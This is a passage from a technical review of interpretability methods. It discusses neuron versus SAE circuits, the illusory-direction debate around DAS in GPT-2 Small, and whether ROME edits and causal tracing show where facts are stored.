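This cut the number of active features by 50–80% without weakening the vector's effect. However, they returned to attribution scores to find the rest of the circuit in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1.

Yin and colleagues use neither masks nor interventions. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the features Z_i and Z_j at two sites over many inputs and predicts the later ones from the earlier ones by sparse linear regression:

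minimise ‖Z_j − Aᵀ Z_i‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The non-zero entries of A are the edges. In tests on native components, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as attribution methods and much faster, both on 16 synthetic networks with known circuits and on the task with two names. SAE features have no known circuit to compare with, and Yin and colleagues offer a qualitative case study. They have not compared CircuitLasso with trained masks.

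Regression also detects statistical dependence rather than causal influence. If two features both respond to a plural subject, one will predict the other even when changing the first would have no effect on the second. CircuitLasso is therefore better suited to finding candidate edges than to confirming them.

### The same task with MLP neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B using the neurons inside the MLP blocks. Their circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP output, which Marks and colleagues had used as "neurons". The down-projection could explain the difference, because each neuron adds a multiple of its own column of W_out to the output, which generally changes all 4,096 entries. A mechanism that depends on one neuron therefore appears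 as thousands of small changes in the output.

With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, set to its value on the current prompt, and needs one backward pass instead of ten. They used this approximation only to choose neurons, and tested the circuits on the original model. About 200 neurons, out of some 459,000 at each token, now gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits were no longer larger than the SAE circuits.

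This removes much of the original argument for dictionary features as circuit units, at least for MLP layers. Using neurons also avoids error nodes, since the neurons reproduce the layer's output exactly. But the comparison used ready-made SAEs with 32,768 features each, and better dictionaries might perform better. The circuit's nodes are also all in the MLP layers, so it does not explain the attention heads, which keep working as usual. The result does not carry over to the residual stream, which has no special axes.

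A circuit with few neurons can still have many edges. When Arora and colleagues added edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness. They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 important neurons. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which match groups that Anthropic researchers had found in another model using cross-layer transcoders. When Arora and colleagues changed each group's activations, the top answer changed as expected for five of the six groups, although they chose the strength of the change separately for each. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital.

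Shabalin and Piotrowski found in attribution graphs that the transcoder features that closely match single neurons are also common in circuits. These features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers, they made up at most a third of the nodes.

The researchers also compared each transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP layer it replaces. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. In layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron-like features alone matched that score, while all the others together reached 0.05. This matters for circuits because an edge describes how a later quantity responds to an earlier one. The features that do not match neurons help reconstruct the layer's output but capture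 little of this response.

Dictionary features are still easier to interpret than neurons. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) report that SAE features do much better than neurons on automated interpretability tests, even when only the most active neurons in each layer count. Shabalin and Piotrowski give an example that may explain why. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features there combine two to four neurons, and some of these features fire only for red. A researcher could use such a feature to label the group of neurons and still measure the group's effect using the neurons themselves.

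## Name position in GPT-2 Small: a direction that changes the output without being used

Together, the neurons of an MLP layer reproduce its output exactly, but a direction trained through those neurons can be misleading. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small that pushes the model towards a different answer, although swapping the whole layer has no such effect. They call this an interpretability illusion. Several developers of DAS replied that it is only a fact about how networks represent information, not an illusion. Part of this disagreement can be checked with arithmetic, and the rest is about what counts as a part of a network.

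### One direction made from two

Let h_b and h_s be the neurons' activations on the base and source inputs, and let δ = h_s − h_b. Swapping along a unit vector v adds (v · δ)v to the base activations. This can change the answer only if the two inputs' activations differ along v, since otherwise v · δ is zero. The MLP's down-projection W_out must also not send v to zero, since otherwise the change cannot reach the output.

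A direction that the model uses has both properties, but v can also get them from two unrelated directions. Let d be a disconnected direction. It differs between the inputs, but W_out d = 0, so no value along it can affect the output. Let m be a dormant direction, perpendicular to d. Moving far enough along m would change the answer, but ordinary activations hardly vary along it, so m · δ is close to zero. Swapping along d alone does nothing, and swapping along m alone does almost nothing. Combining them in equal parts gives

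v = (d + m)/√2
h_new = h_b + ½ (d · δ)(d + m)
W_out h_new = W_out h_b + ½ (d · δ) W_out m

In the last term, the difference between the inputs comes from d and the effect on the output comes from m. The swap turns variation that could not affect the output into movement along m that ordinary inputs never produce.

If v lies at an angle α from d, the factor of ½ becomes cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. Training that rewards a larger effect therefore favours an even mix of the two directions.

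### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its input weights are (1, 0, 1) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so

hidden state = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, since it is always 0 but would affect the output if it were not. The third carries the number through the network. The table shows what happens when the base is 1 and the source is 5.

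| What is swapped | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

In the fifth row, the two hidden states differ by 4 along the first unit. Half of that difference goes to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The second unit's new value of 2 is multiplied by its output weight of 2 to contribute 4, and the third unit still contributes 1 from the base, for a total of 5.

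For any base x and source x′, the hidden state likewise becomes ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′. The hypothesis that this direction stores the input would therefore get an IIA of 100%, even though the unit that normally carries the input still holds x.

In the fourth row, swapping the first two units together has no effect, although the plane they span contains the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. When both units take their values from the source, the second gets its usual 0. Swapping a subspace can therefore have a large effect even when swapping a larger subspace that contains it has none.

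### Choosing between two names

When a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) identifies the circuit the model uses for this task, called indirect object identification. The model detects which name occurs twice and outputs the other one. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, write a signal at the last token that mainly marks either the first or the second name in the sentence as the one to avoid. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, receive this signal, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

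The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it. This made it a good place to look for the illusion. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on the MLP's 3,072 neurons and another on the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token.

The tests of these directions used pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the names. One prompt might begin "Then, Mary and John went to the store" and the other "Then, John and Mary went to the store", and both continue "John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary for both. If a swap transfers only the position signal, the name movers should attend to the wrong name and the model should output John, which neither prompt would normally produce. The test sentences used a template, names, objects and places that were not in the training data.

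The main measure is the drop in the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one:

drop = 1 − (difference after the swap) / (difference before)

A drop of 0% means no change, and 100% means the two names are tied. A drop above 100% means the model now ranks the wrong name higher, and a negative drop means it has become more confident in the right one. The table also gives the share of swaps after which the model answered with the wrong name.

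| What is swapped | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The logit difference averages about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7% drop in that difference reduces the odds to roughly 6 to 1. That is a large effect for one direction in one layer, especially since swapping the entire layer slightly improved the odds of the right name.

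### The null-space test

To find out where this effect comes from, Makelov and colleagues split the MLP direction into a part in the null space of W_out and a part in its row space. The null-space part cannot affect the output, so if the direction carries the position signal, its row-space part should do about as well alone. It did much worse, with a drop of 13.5%.

The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the even mix the derivation predicts. A random direction would have lengths of about 0.87 and 0.50, because the null space takes up three quarters of the dimensions. The null-space part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part. The row-space part still varies a little with name order, so it is only relatively dormant.

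The lengths also give a rough estimate of how much each part contributes. Swapping along the row-space part alone requires rescaling it to length 1, which multiplies its effect by 1/0.75². If the model responds roughly linearly, variation in the row space therefore accounts for about 0.75² × 13.5, or 8, of the 46.7 points, and variation in the null space accounts for the other 39.

Measurements of the MLP's output support this account. That output normally depends only weakly on name order, at least along the direction to which the name movers are most sensitive. After the swap, it depends on name order strongly and in the opposite direction.

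The residual-stream direction passed the same test, with a drop of 127.5% for its row-space part. But the test is less clear-cut here, because every direction in the residual stream connects to something later in the model. Makelov and colleagues therefore defined the row space as the 192 dimensions that three name movers use to compute where to attend. Other heads can use the remaining 576 dimensions, which may be why the null-space part still had an effect of 13.9%.

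Two other checks give stronger evidence that the model uses this direction. Makelov and colleagues computed the gradient of the name movers' attention to the two names, which gives the direction that shifts their attention most. The gradient's cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors, and swapping along the gradient produced a drop of 111.5%. They also measured what every head and MLP writes along the DAS direction. Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal wrote different values for the two name orders.

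Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers have written at a token passes through it. In the version published at ICLR 2024, they also state that a direction there cannot affect the output while being dormant. Their own three-unit network is a counterexample to the general claim. Everything in that network passes through the hidden layer, yet the second unit is dormant and the illusory direction still changes the output. The residual stream may be a safer place to search, but a direction found there still needs checks like these.

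The residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, so such a result is not a reliable sign of the illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most such cases to the training objective.

### Larger subspaces and random weights

A single direction might do badly because the MLP layer stores name position in a larger subspace. To test this, Makelov and colleagues trained 100-dimensional subspaces in both the MLP layer and the residual stream. In the MLP layer, the drop rose to 62% and the share of flipped answers to 13%, compared with 190% and 89% in the residual stream.

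They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its null-space and row-space parts and swapped the 200-dimensional span of these parts. This subspace contains the original one, but swapping the two parts separately stops differences in the null space from causing movement in the row space. In the MLP, the drop shrank to 17%, and 2% of answers flipped. In the residual stream, the results hardly changed, with a drop of 200% and 86% of answers flipped. The MLP result corresponds to swapping the first two units of the toy network together.

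In another check, Makelov and colleagues replaced the learned weights in a copy of the MLP layer with random ones, scaled so that the copy's outputs had the same size as the real layer's. They trained a DAS direction on the copy's neurons. They left the real layer running and added to the real layer's output the change that the swap caused in the copy's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one in the trained layer.

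DAS can succeed on a random layer, which has learned nothing about names, so its success on a trained layer does not show that the layer has learned to represent them. The trained layer may still play a part in the task, but the direction's effect is not evidence that it does.

### Why such directions should be common

The random-weight result suggests that the layer's position in the network matters more than its contents. Makelov and colleagues argue this more generally. Suppose an early component writes a feature along some direction r of the residual stream, a later component reads it there, and an MLP layer in between plays no part. That layer's neurons should still contain both ingredients of the illusion.

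The dormant direction exists because the neurons outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, W_out has full rank, so some combination of the 3,072 neurons can write any of the stream's directions. In particular, the combination

m = W_out⁺ r

writes exactly r, where W_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_out. If the layer has no role in the task, its activations should hardly vary along m when the feature changes.

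The disconnected direction exists because the layer receives the feature whether or not it uses it. The input matrix W_in also has full rank, so the feature survives the expansion to 3,072 dimensions. The nonlinear function could then destroy the feature, but mostly seems to add noise. Makelov and colleagues compared the geometry of activations before and after the nonlinear function, keeping only the null-space part of the activations afterwards. In every layer except the first, one geometry explained about 80% or more of the variance in the other. They also proved that if the geometry survives exactly, two classes of inputs remain separable by a flat boundary.

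Another experiment moved the residual stream a short distance forwards or backwards along a random direction, then trained a classifier to tell from the neurons which way it had moved. The classifier was 99.6% accurate when the movement was a tenth of the stream's typical length and 83% accurate when it was a thousandth.

This is a good argument that suitable directions exist, but it doesn't establish how strong their effects will be. The feature may be weak after the nonlinear function, and the swap can move the activation along m only as far as the inputs differ along d. Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on sentences with only two names. They expected it to find working directions in every layer, but the effects were small outside the layers involved in the circuit. So the illusion depends on a layer's position relative to the circuit, and DAS cannot produce a strong effect in every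 layer.

### Four per cent of answers

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (Geiger also co-wrote the ICLR version of the original paper.) They reproduced the main results, with an IIA of about 4% for a direction in the MLP neurons and 70% for one in the residual stream. But they read the 4% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 Small answers about 91% of the prompts correctly and their earlier work on Alpaca reached an IIA of around 85%. They argue that a researcher who relied on IIA would never have concluded that this MLP represents name position.

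They add that the logit difference can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model behaves exactly as before. The arithmetic is right, but the example is unlike the experiment, where the odds of the right name started at about 33 to 1 and fell to about 6 to 1.

IIA can also be too strict for a single component. Four heads write the position signal, so changing one source of it may not flip the answer. Wu and colleagues trained a separate direction on each head in layer 8, and every one scored 0%, including those for heads 6 and 10, which both sides accept as part of the known circuit. Those two heads together scored less than 20%. The MLP's score of 4% therefore doesn't establish that it contains nothing relevant.

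Neither measure is enough alone, because the logit difference detects partial contributions, including spurious ones, while IIA misses contributions that change the answer only in combination with others. The low IIA limits what the name experiment shows, since the illusory direction rarely changed the model's answer. In the fact-recall experiment, single directions often did.

Wu and colleagues also object to drawing conclusions from how clearly activations separate the two name orders, because an activation can track a concept closely without affecting any answer that depends on it. The warning is fair, but the main evidence comes from swaps, in particular the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% when only the row-space part is swapped.

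### Does the test reject the true unit?

Their most technical objection is that the null-space test would reject directions that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, the third unit obviously carries the signal. The row space consists of multiples of the output weights (0, 2, 1), so this unit splits as

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

with the null-space part first and the row-space part second. With base 1 and source 5, δ is (4, 0, 4). Wu and colleagues put the row-space part into the swap formula as it stands:

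v_row · δ = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8
change in hidden state = 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16)
output = 1 + 2 × 0.32 + 0.16 = 1.8

The full swap gives 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains and the true unit appears to be illusory.

This calculation is correct for the vector they used, but it does not describe a subspace swap. The formula copies the source's value only if the vector has length 1. The row-space part has length √0.2, or about 0.45, and the formula multiplies by this length twice, so the base moves only a fifth of the way to the source's value. The missing four fifths result from the vector's length and are not evidence about the unit's role in the network.

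The row-space part, rescaled to length 1, is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The swap then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden state, and the output is 1 + 3.2 + 0.8 = 5. The illusory direction gives the same result, as the table shows.

| Direction | Full swap | Row-space part, unscaled | Row-space part, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The true unit looks worse than the illusory direction without rescaling and identical to it with rescaling. The network has only one output, so its row space is one-dimensional. The row-space parts of any two directions that can affect the output therefore differ only in length and sign, and the test with rescaling cannot distinguish them.

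Rescaling both parts removes the illusory effect, because the full swap and the row-space swap then both give 5. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code does rescale both parts, but they state that this would make the effect even larger and so count further against the third unit.

The mistake probably comes from their formula for the effect:

(v_null · δ) × (output weights · v_row) = 3.2 × 1 = 3.2

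This equals the gap between 5 and 1.8. Rescaling both parts raises the product to 8, but the rescaled parts no longer add up to v, so the product no longer measures the gap between the two swaps.

The objection therefore fails against the test that Makelov and colleagues ran. But the toy network doesn't support the test either, because an illusory direction passes it. The test works if the third unit belongs to a different component, such as a connection that bypasses a layer made up of the first two units. The row space of that layer is then just the second unit, which is always 0, so swapping the row-space part of the illusory direction leaves the output at 1. Swapping the whole layer also leaves the output at 1.

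GPT-2 Small resembles this second arrangement. The position signal bypasses the layer 8 MLP through the residual stream, and swapping the whole MLP does not transfer it. So the test is useful only after the researcher has decided where one component ends and the next begins.

### Whether layers and heads are privileged

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this decision matters, and show it by rotating the toy network's hidden layer. The new axes are

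(1, 1, 0)/√2
(−1, 1, −2)/√6
(−1, 1, 1)/√3

In these coordinates, the hidden state is (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The network computes the same function as before, but the illusory direction is now the first axis and carries the signal. The second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant. The original third unit is now a mixture of those two axes, so a researcher who began with this version would call that unit the illusion.

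The function itself gives no reason to prefer one version over the other. Makelov and colleagues reply that a real transformer does, because the corresponding rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with activations from other components. They think this would make explanations more complicated, since researchers have found that attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work. Attention heads dominate tasks that move text around within a prompt, while MLP layers seem to matter more for recalling facts and common word pairs.

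This is a reasonable working assumption, but the evidence for it comes mostly from experiments that already used heads and layers as units. It is also in tension with the case for learned coordinates, which assumes that a network's variables need not match its built-in parts. Allowing rotations within a component but not across components would reconcile the two views. But that rule needs its own justification, and the residual stream already mixes the outputs of many components.

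### Whether cancelling subspaces are real

Wu and colleagues describe the toy network differently. If one rotates only the first two units by 45 degrees, the three coordinates contribute

output = x − x + x

The output can be written as x − x + x. The illusory direction supplies the first term, the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane supplies the second, and the third unit supplies the last. Swapping only the first term gives x′ − x + x, which is x′. On this view, the network copies its input in two ways, and the swap reveals one of them. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common, but regard them as latent causal structure that a good method should find.

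They also point out that ordinary activations cover only part of the space, and that this part need not be perpendicular to the null space. A direction the model uses will therefore often have a null-space part. Whether a direction shows the illusion depends on how much of its effect relies on that part, not on whether the part exists.

Makelov and colleagues accept the algebra of cancellation and agree that it sometimes happens in real models, where some attention heads counteract others. They doubt it happens here for three reasons. First, directions with strong effects that almost exactly cancel should be rare. Second, known circuits are sparse, but the argument about intermediate layers implies that every MLP between two communicating components has a hidden role. Third, the direction also exists when the weights are random.

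The last reason is the most persuasive. A pair of cancelling directions exists in an untrained layer because the layer has more neurons than outputs, and we learn nothing about what training produced by calling it structure. Wu and colleagues are still right that the swap reveals something true about the network, namely how it responds to a state it does not normally enter, but we learn very little from this about how the network normally chooses between Mary and John.

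On ordinary prompts from this task, two contributions that always cancel have the same effect as no contribution. The two descriptions would lead to different predictions only if, on some natural input, the contributions no longer cancelled and the MLP began to write name position by itself. Makelov and colleagues searched web text for passages where the residual-stream direction takes extreme values. A similar search for passages where this MLP writes along that direction would be better evidence than more swaps between the same kinds of sentences.

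### How later researchers have used the distinction

Huang and Hahn argue that their unsupervised blocks largely avoid the problem, partly because the blocks are nearly independent of each other. The toy network shows why independence should help. The illusory direction has the value x/√2 and the perpendicular direction in the same plane has the value −x/√2, so each determines the other. A method that looks for independent blocks would therefore put both directions in the same block. It would also keep the first and third units together, since both equal x, so it could not identify which one carries the signal.

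Dictionary features can have the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey, describes a feature whose label and effect on the output both look correct, although its activation comes from a disconnected coordinate and its effect from a dormant one. The survey recommends testing the two parts separately. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports finding causal abstractions that depend on spurious pathways, using alignment maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

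## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL: patches, weight edits and where a fact is stored

In the name experiment, the misleading MLP direction changed the model's answer only about 4% of the time. Makelov and colleagues found a much stronger effect for factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, swapping activations along one trained direction in one MLP layer often changes the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The result is also relevant to model editing, which rewrites a fact by changing an MLP layer's weights. Some researchers have taken a successful edit as a sign that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

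### One direction for each pair of facts

Makelov and colleagues took the first 1,000 entries of CounterFact, a dataset for testing model edits, and kept the facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. They drew 40 pairs of these facts across eight relations. The two facts in a pair share a relation, as in the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

For each pair, DAS trained a single direction in the space of a layer's neurons. The swap took the value along that direction from the last token of "Colosseum" and put it at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", where earlier work had found that models retrieve such facts. Training maximised the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris".

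Swaps along the trained directions very often produced the other fact's answer. The paper charts the success rates by layer without listing the numbers, and *A Reply to Makelov et al.* describes these rates as seemingly perfect. The effect disappeared when the swaps used only the row-space part of each direction. Swapping all the neurons in the layer had a negligible effect on the difference between the two answers' scores.

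The null-space part of the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the difference between the two subjects' activations. The row-space part is perpendicular to the null-space part, so its similarity to that difference can be at most 0.44. As in the name experiment, most of the variation is along a disconnected direction, while the effect comes from a relatively dormant one.

The whole-layer swap is weaker evidence here than it was for names. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, point out that a single layer contributes little to recalling a fact, so they restore ten layers at a time when they look for that contribution. Swapping one MLP layer might therefore do little even if that layer helps with recall. The comparison shows that the trained direction does something other than transfer the layer's usual contribution, but it doesn't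 show that the layer has no role.

### Editing one fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the editing method ROME (rank-one model editing) in 2022. It changes the down-projection of one MLP layer to

W′ = W_out + a bᵀ

where a and b are vectors. For any neuron activations x, the edited layer outputs

W′x = W_out x + (b · x) a

so b sets how strongly the edit responds to x, and a is what the edit adds to the residual stream. Let k be the average activation at the subject's last token over many prompts, and let t be a layer output that makes the model give the new answer. ROME then uses

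a = t − W_out k
b = Σ⁻¹k / (kᵀΣ⁻¹k)

where Σ describes how the neurons vary together on ordinary text. Since b · k = 1, the layer outputs exactly t for this subject. Makelov and colleagues prove that, if activations are normally distributed around zero, this choice of b minimises the variance of what the edit adds on other inputs.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer. They added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer gave the answer, restored part of the internal state from a clean run, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. On average, the effects were largest for MLP layers in the early to middle part of the model.

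Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing an individual fact predicts where an edit to it will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalls correctly. They restored five MLP layers at a time and scored edits by

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If edits worked best where a fact is stored, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

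These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found no relationship between tracing results and edit success in GPT-2 XL, or when they scored edits on paraphrased prompts. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and adding the tracing results raised that by at most 3.2 percentage points.

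As an explanation, they suggested that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. They found this puzzling because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

### Turning a swap into an edit

Like the rank-one edit, a swap along a unit vector v adds a fixed vector, W_out v, to the layer's output, multiplied by a number that depends on the activation. Makelov and colleagues show that every such swap has a matching edit. If x_A is the activation at the Eiffel Tower and x_B the one at the Colosseum, the matching edit has

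a = (v · (x_B − x_A)) W_out v

and any b for which b · x_A = 1. At the patched token, the edit and the swap give exactly the same layer output. The edit also acts on every other token, but when Makelov and colleagues tested this, it made a negligible difference to the model's answers.

The three-unit network from the previous section illustrates such an edit if we treat the first two units as the layer and the third as bypassing it. With base 1 and source 5, the illusory swap made the layer add 4 to the output. The matching edit has a = 4 and b = (1, 0), which changes the layer's output weights from (0, 2) to (4, 2). On an input of 1, the network now outputs 5 without any swap.

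Before the edit, the layer contributed nothing to the output. It had only a unit that varied with the input, which the edit connected to the output. The edit is also crude, since an input of 3 now gives 15. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so ROME can much more easily find a vector b that responds to one subject and only weakly to others.

Going from an edit to a swap is harder. Because v must have length 1, Makelov and colleagues found that a true swap could not match the size of ROME's changes. They therefore used a looser intervention,

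new activation = x − (v · x) v

where v can have any length. It has no source prompt, and it multiplies the activation's component along v by 1 − L², where L is the length of v. Only when L is 1 does it set that component to a fixed value, as a swap would. To imitate an edit, they chose

v = α W_out⁺ a + u, with W_out u = 0

The first part makes the intervention write along a. The second part, u, cannot affect the output directly, so it could be chosen to make v · x match −(b · x)/α as closely as possible. The intervention then adds roughly (b · x) a, as ROME does.

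In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the imitation was very similar to ROME in rewrite scores, in the direction along which it reads the activation, and in the total variance it adds to the layer's output. When Makelov and colleagues kept only the row-space part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

That last result is less striking than it sounds, because only u was fitted to respond to the subject. The vector a, which the edit writes, fixes the row-space part, so removing u removes most of the intervention's sensitivity to the subject. The low scores confirm that the imitation depends on the null space, but they are not independent evidence about where GPT-2 XL stores the fact.

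The algebra nevertheless explains the puzzle that Hase and colleagues found. For an edit to work, the layer's activations must distinguish the subject from others, and later layers must be able to turn the vector a into the new answer. Many layers should meet both conditions, for the same reasons that illusory directions should be common. Neither condition requires the old fact to be stored in the layer. The second condition would also explain why the last layer is an exception. An edit there changes the stream at the subject's token after the last attention block has run, so nothing can carry the change to the final token.

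Makelov and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model. In their view, the illusion lies in concluding from a successful edit that the layer stored the fact.

### What one pair of facts can show

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* objects to training and testing a direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction shows only that the model follows the algorithm "return the source's answer", which is true of any model that answers the source prompt and doesn't explain how it does so. The direction also has 6,400 entries, one for each neuron in the layer, but is fitted to only one pair. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on others, and they expect directions trained on a single pair to fail that test.

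They are right that DAS should not be used this way to find a variable. A direction fitted to the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum does not show whether the layer represents the locations of landmarks in general. The name experiment did test on new names and sentences, but its MLP direction rarely changed the answer. So neither experiment found a misleading MLP direction that both works on unseen examples and usually changes the answer.

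The objection is much weaker against the claim about editing. ROME is also fitted to one subject and one new answer, and it is not meant to change other facts. If it is easy to find a direction that fits a single pair, that is another reason not to treat successfully editing one fact as evidence of where the fact was stored.

It is therefore still true that neither a successful one-direction swap nor a successful edit shows that a layer stores a fact. The explanation of editing also holds, with some limits. The imitation of ROME is close only in some layers, and Makelov and colleagues did not check whether it also changes related facts as a good edit should. They also did not show that the edited layers lack the original facts.

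### Localisation and editing since 2025

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached the same negative conclusion for a different behaviour. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca, where linear probes had singled out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads. Editing these heads with a simple steering vector worked far better than editing random sets of 16, but this apparent advantage came from using a weak edit. When Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random sets often did just as well as the chosen one, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective, although none had high probe accuracy.

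Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. One fixed layer per dataset usually did almost as well as the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL scored 0.987 with the fixed layer and 1.000 with the best layers. On WikiBio, a harder dataset, the scores were 0.826 and 0.890. Even a perfect method for locating individual facts would therefore often do little to improve the choice of which layer to edit.

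Datta and colleagues report that causal tracing is still better than choosing a layer at random. Their own method compares the gradients for the old and new answers within each layer. On GPT-2 XL, it beat tracing in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and editing method, though the average gain in the overall score was only about 2%.

Tracing can look much more useful when researchers average its effects over many facts. Park and Jo studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, average tracing effects and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the relationship was much weaker, and Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by measuring editing success directly. The LLaDA result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether differences between individual facts predict editing success at a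 given layer. A range of layers can be good for editing in general even if tracing a particular fact does not improve the choice of layer.

The practical gain from using tracing to choose which layers to edit can also be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to Gemma 3 succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% in the last three layers. Edits in the traced layers scored higher on a harder test of generalisation, 75.0% against 70.9%, but lower on a harder test of whether other knowledge stayed unchanged.

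Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses it to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B, and also compares eight candidate ranges by editing the same 1,000 facts in each. Trial edits are the most direct way to choose a layer, but they cannot show where the original fact is stored, because an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored it.

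## Untrained networks and flexible maps: finding an algorithm where there is no ability

Like a weight edit, a trained alignment map might give a network something it never learned, in this case an algorithm. One way to check is to search for a map on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task. Any algorithm found there must come from the search, because the network was never trained.

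Geiger and colleagues ran this control in the paper that introduced DAS. They froze randomly initialised networks that scored 50% on hierarchical equality, which is chance, and trained rotations on their hidden layers. The input had 16 dimensions, four for each of the four objects. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

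They took this as a check that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". The results from the small networks support that conclusion, but those from the wide networks don't. The small-network results are reassuring for the trained equality network, whose layers had only 16 or 32 neurons. A wide random layer computes many functions of its input, and a rotation can probably find a combination of them that behaves somewhat like an equality check.

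These experiments used only rotations. Geiger and colleagues doubted that anyone would need a non-linear map, because the connections between layers are linear.

### Why any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues worked out what happens when the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then has a perfect alignment with every network that solves the task, so that IIA is 100% over all possible swaps. The theorem has five assumptions:

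- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
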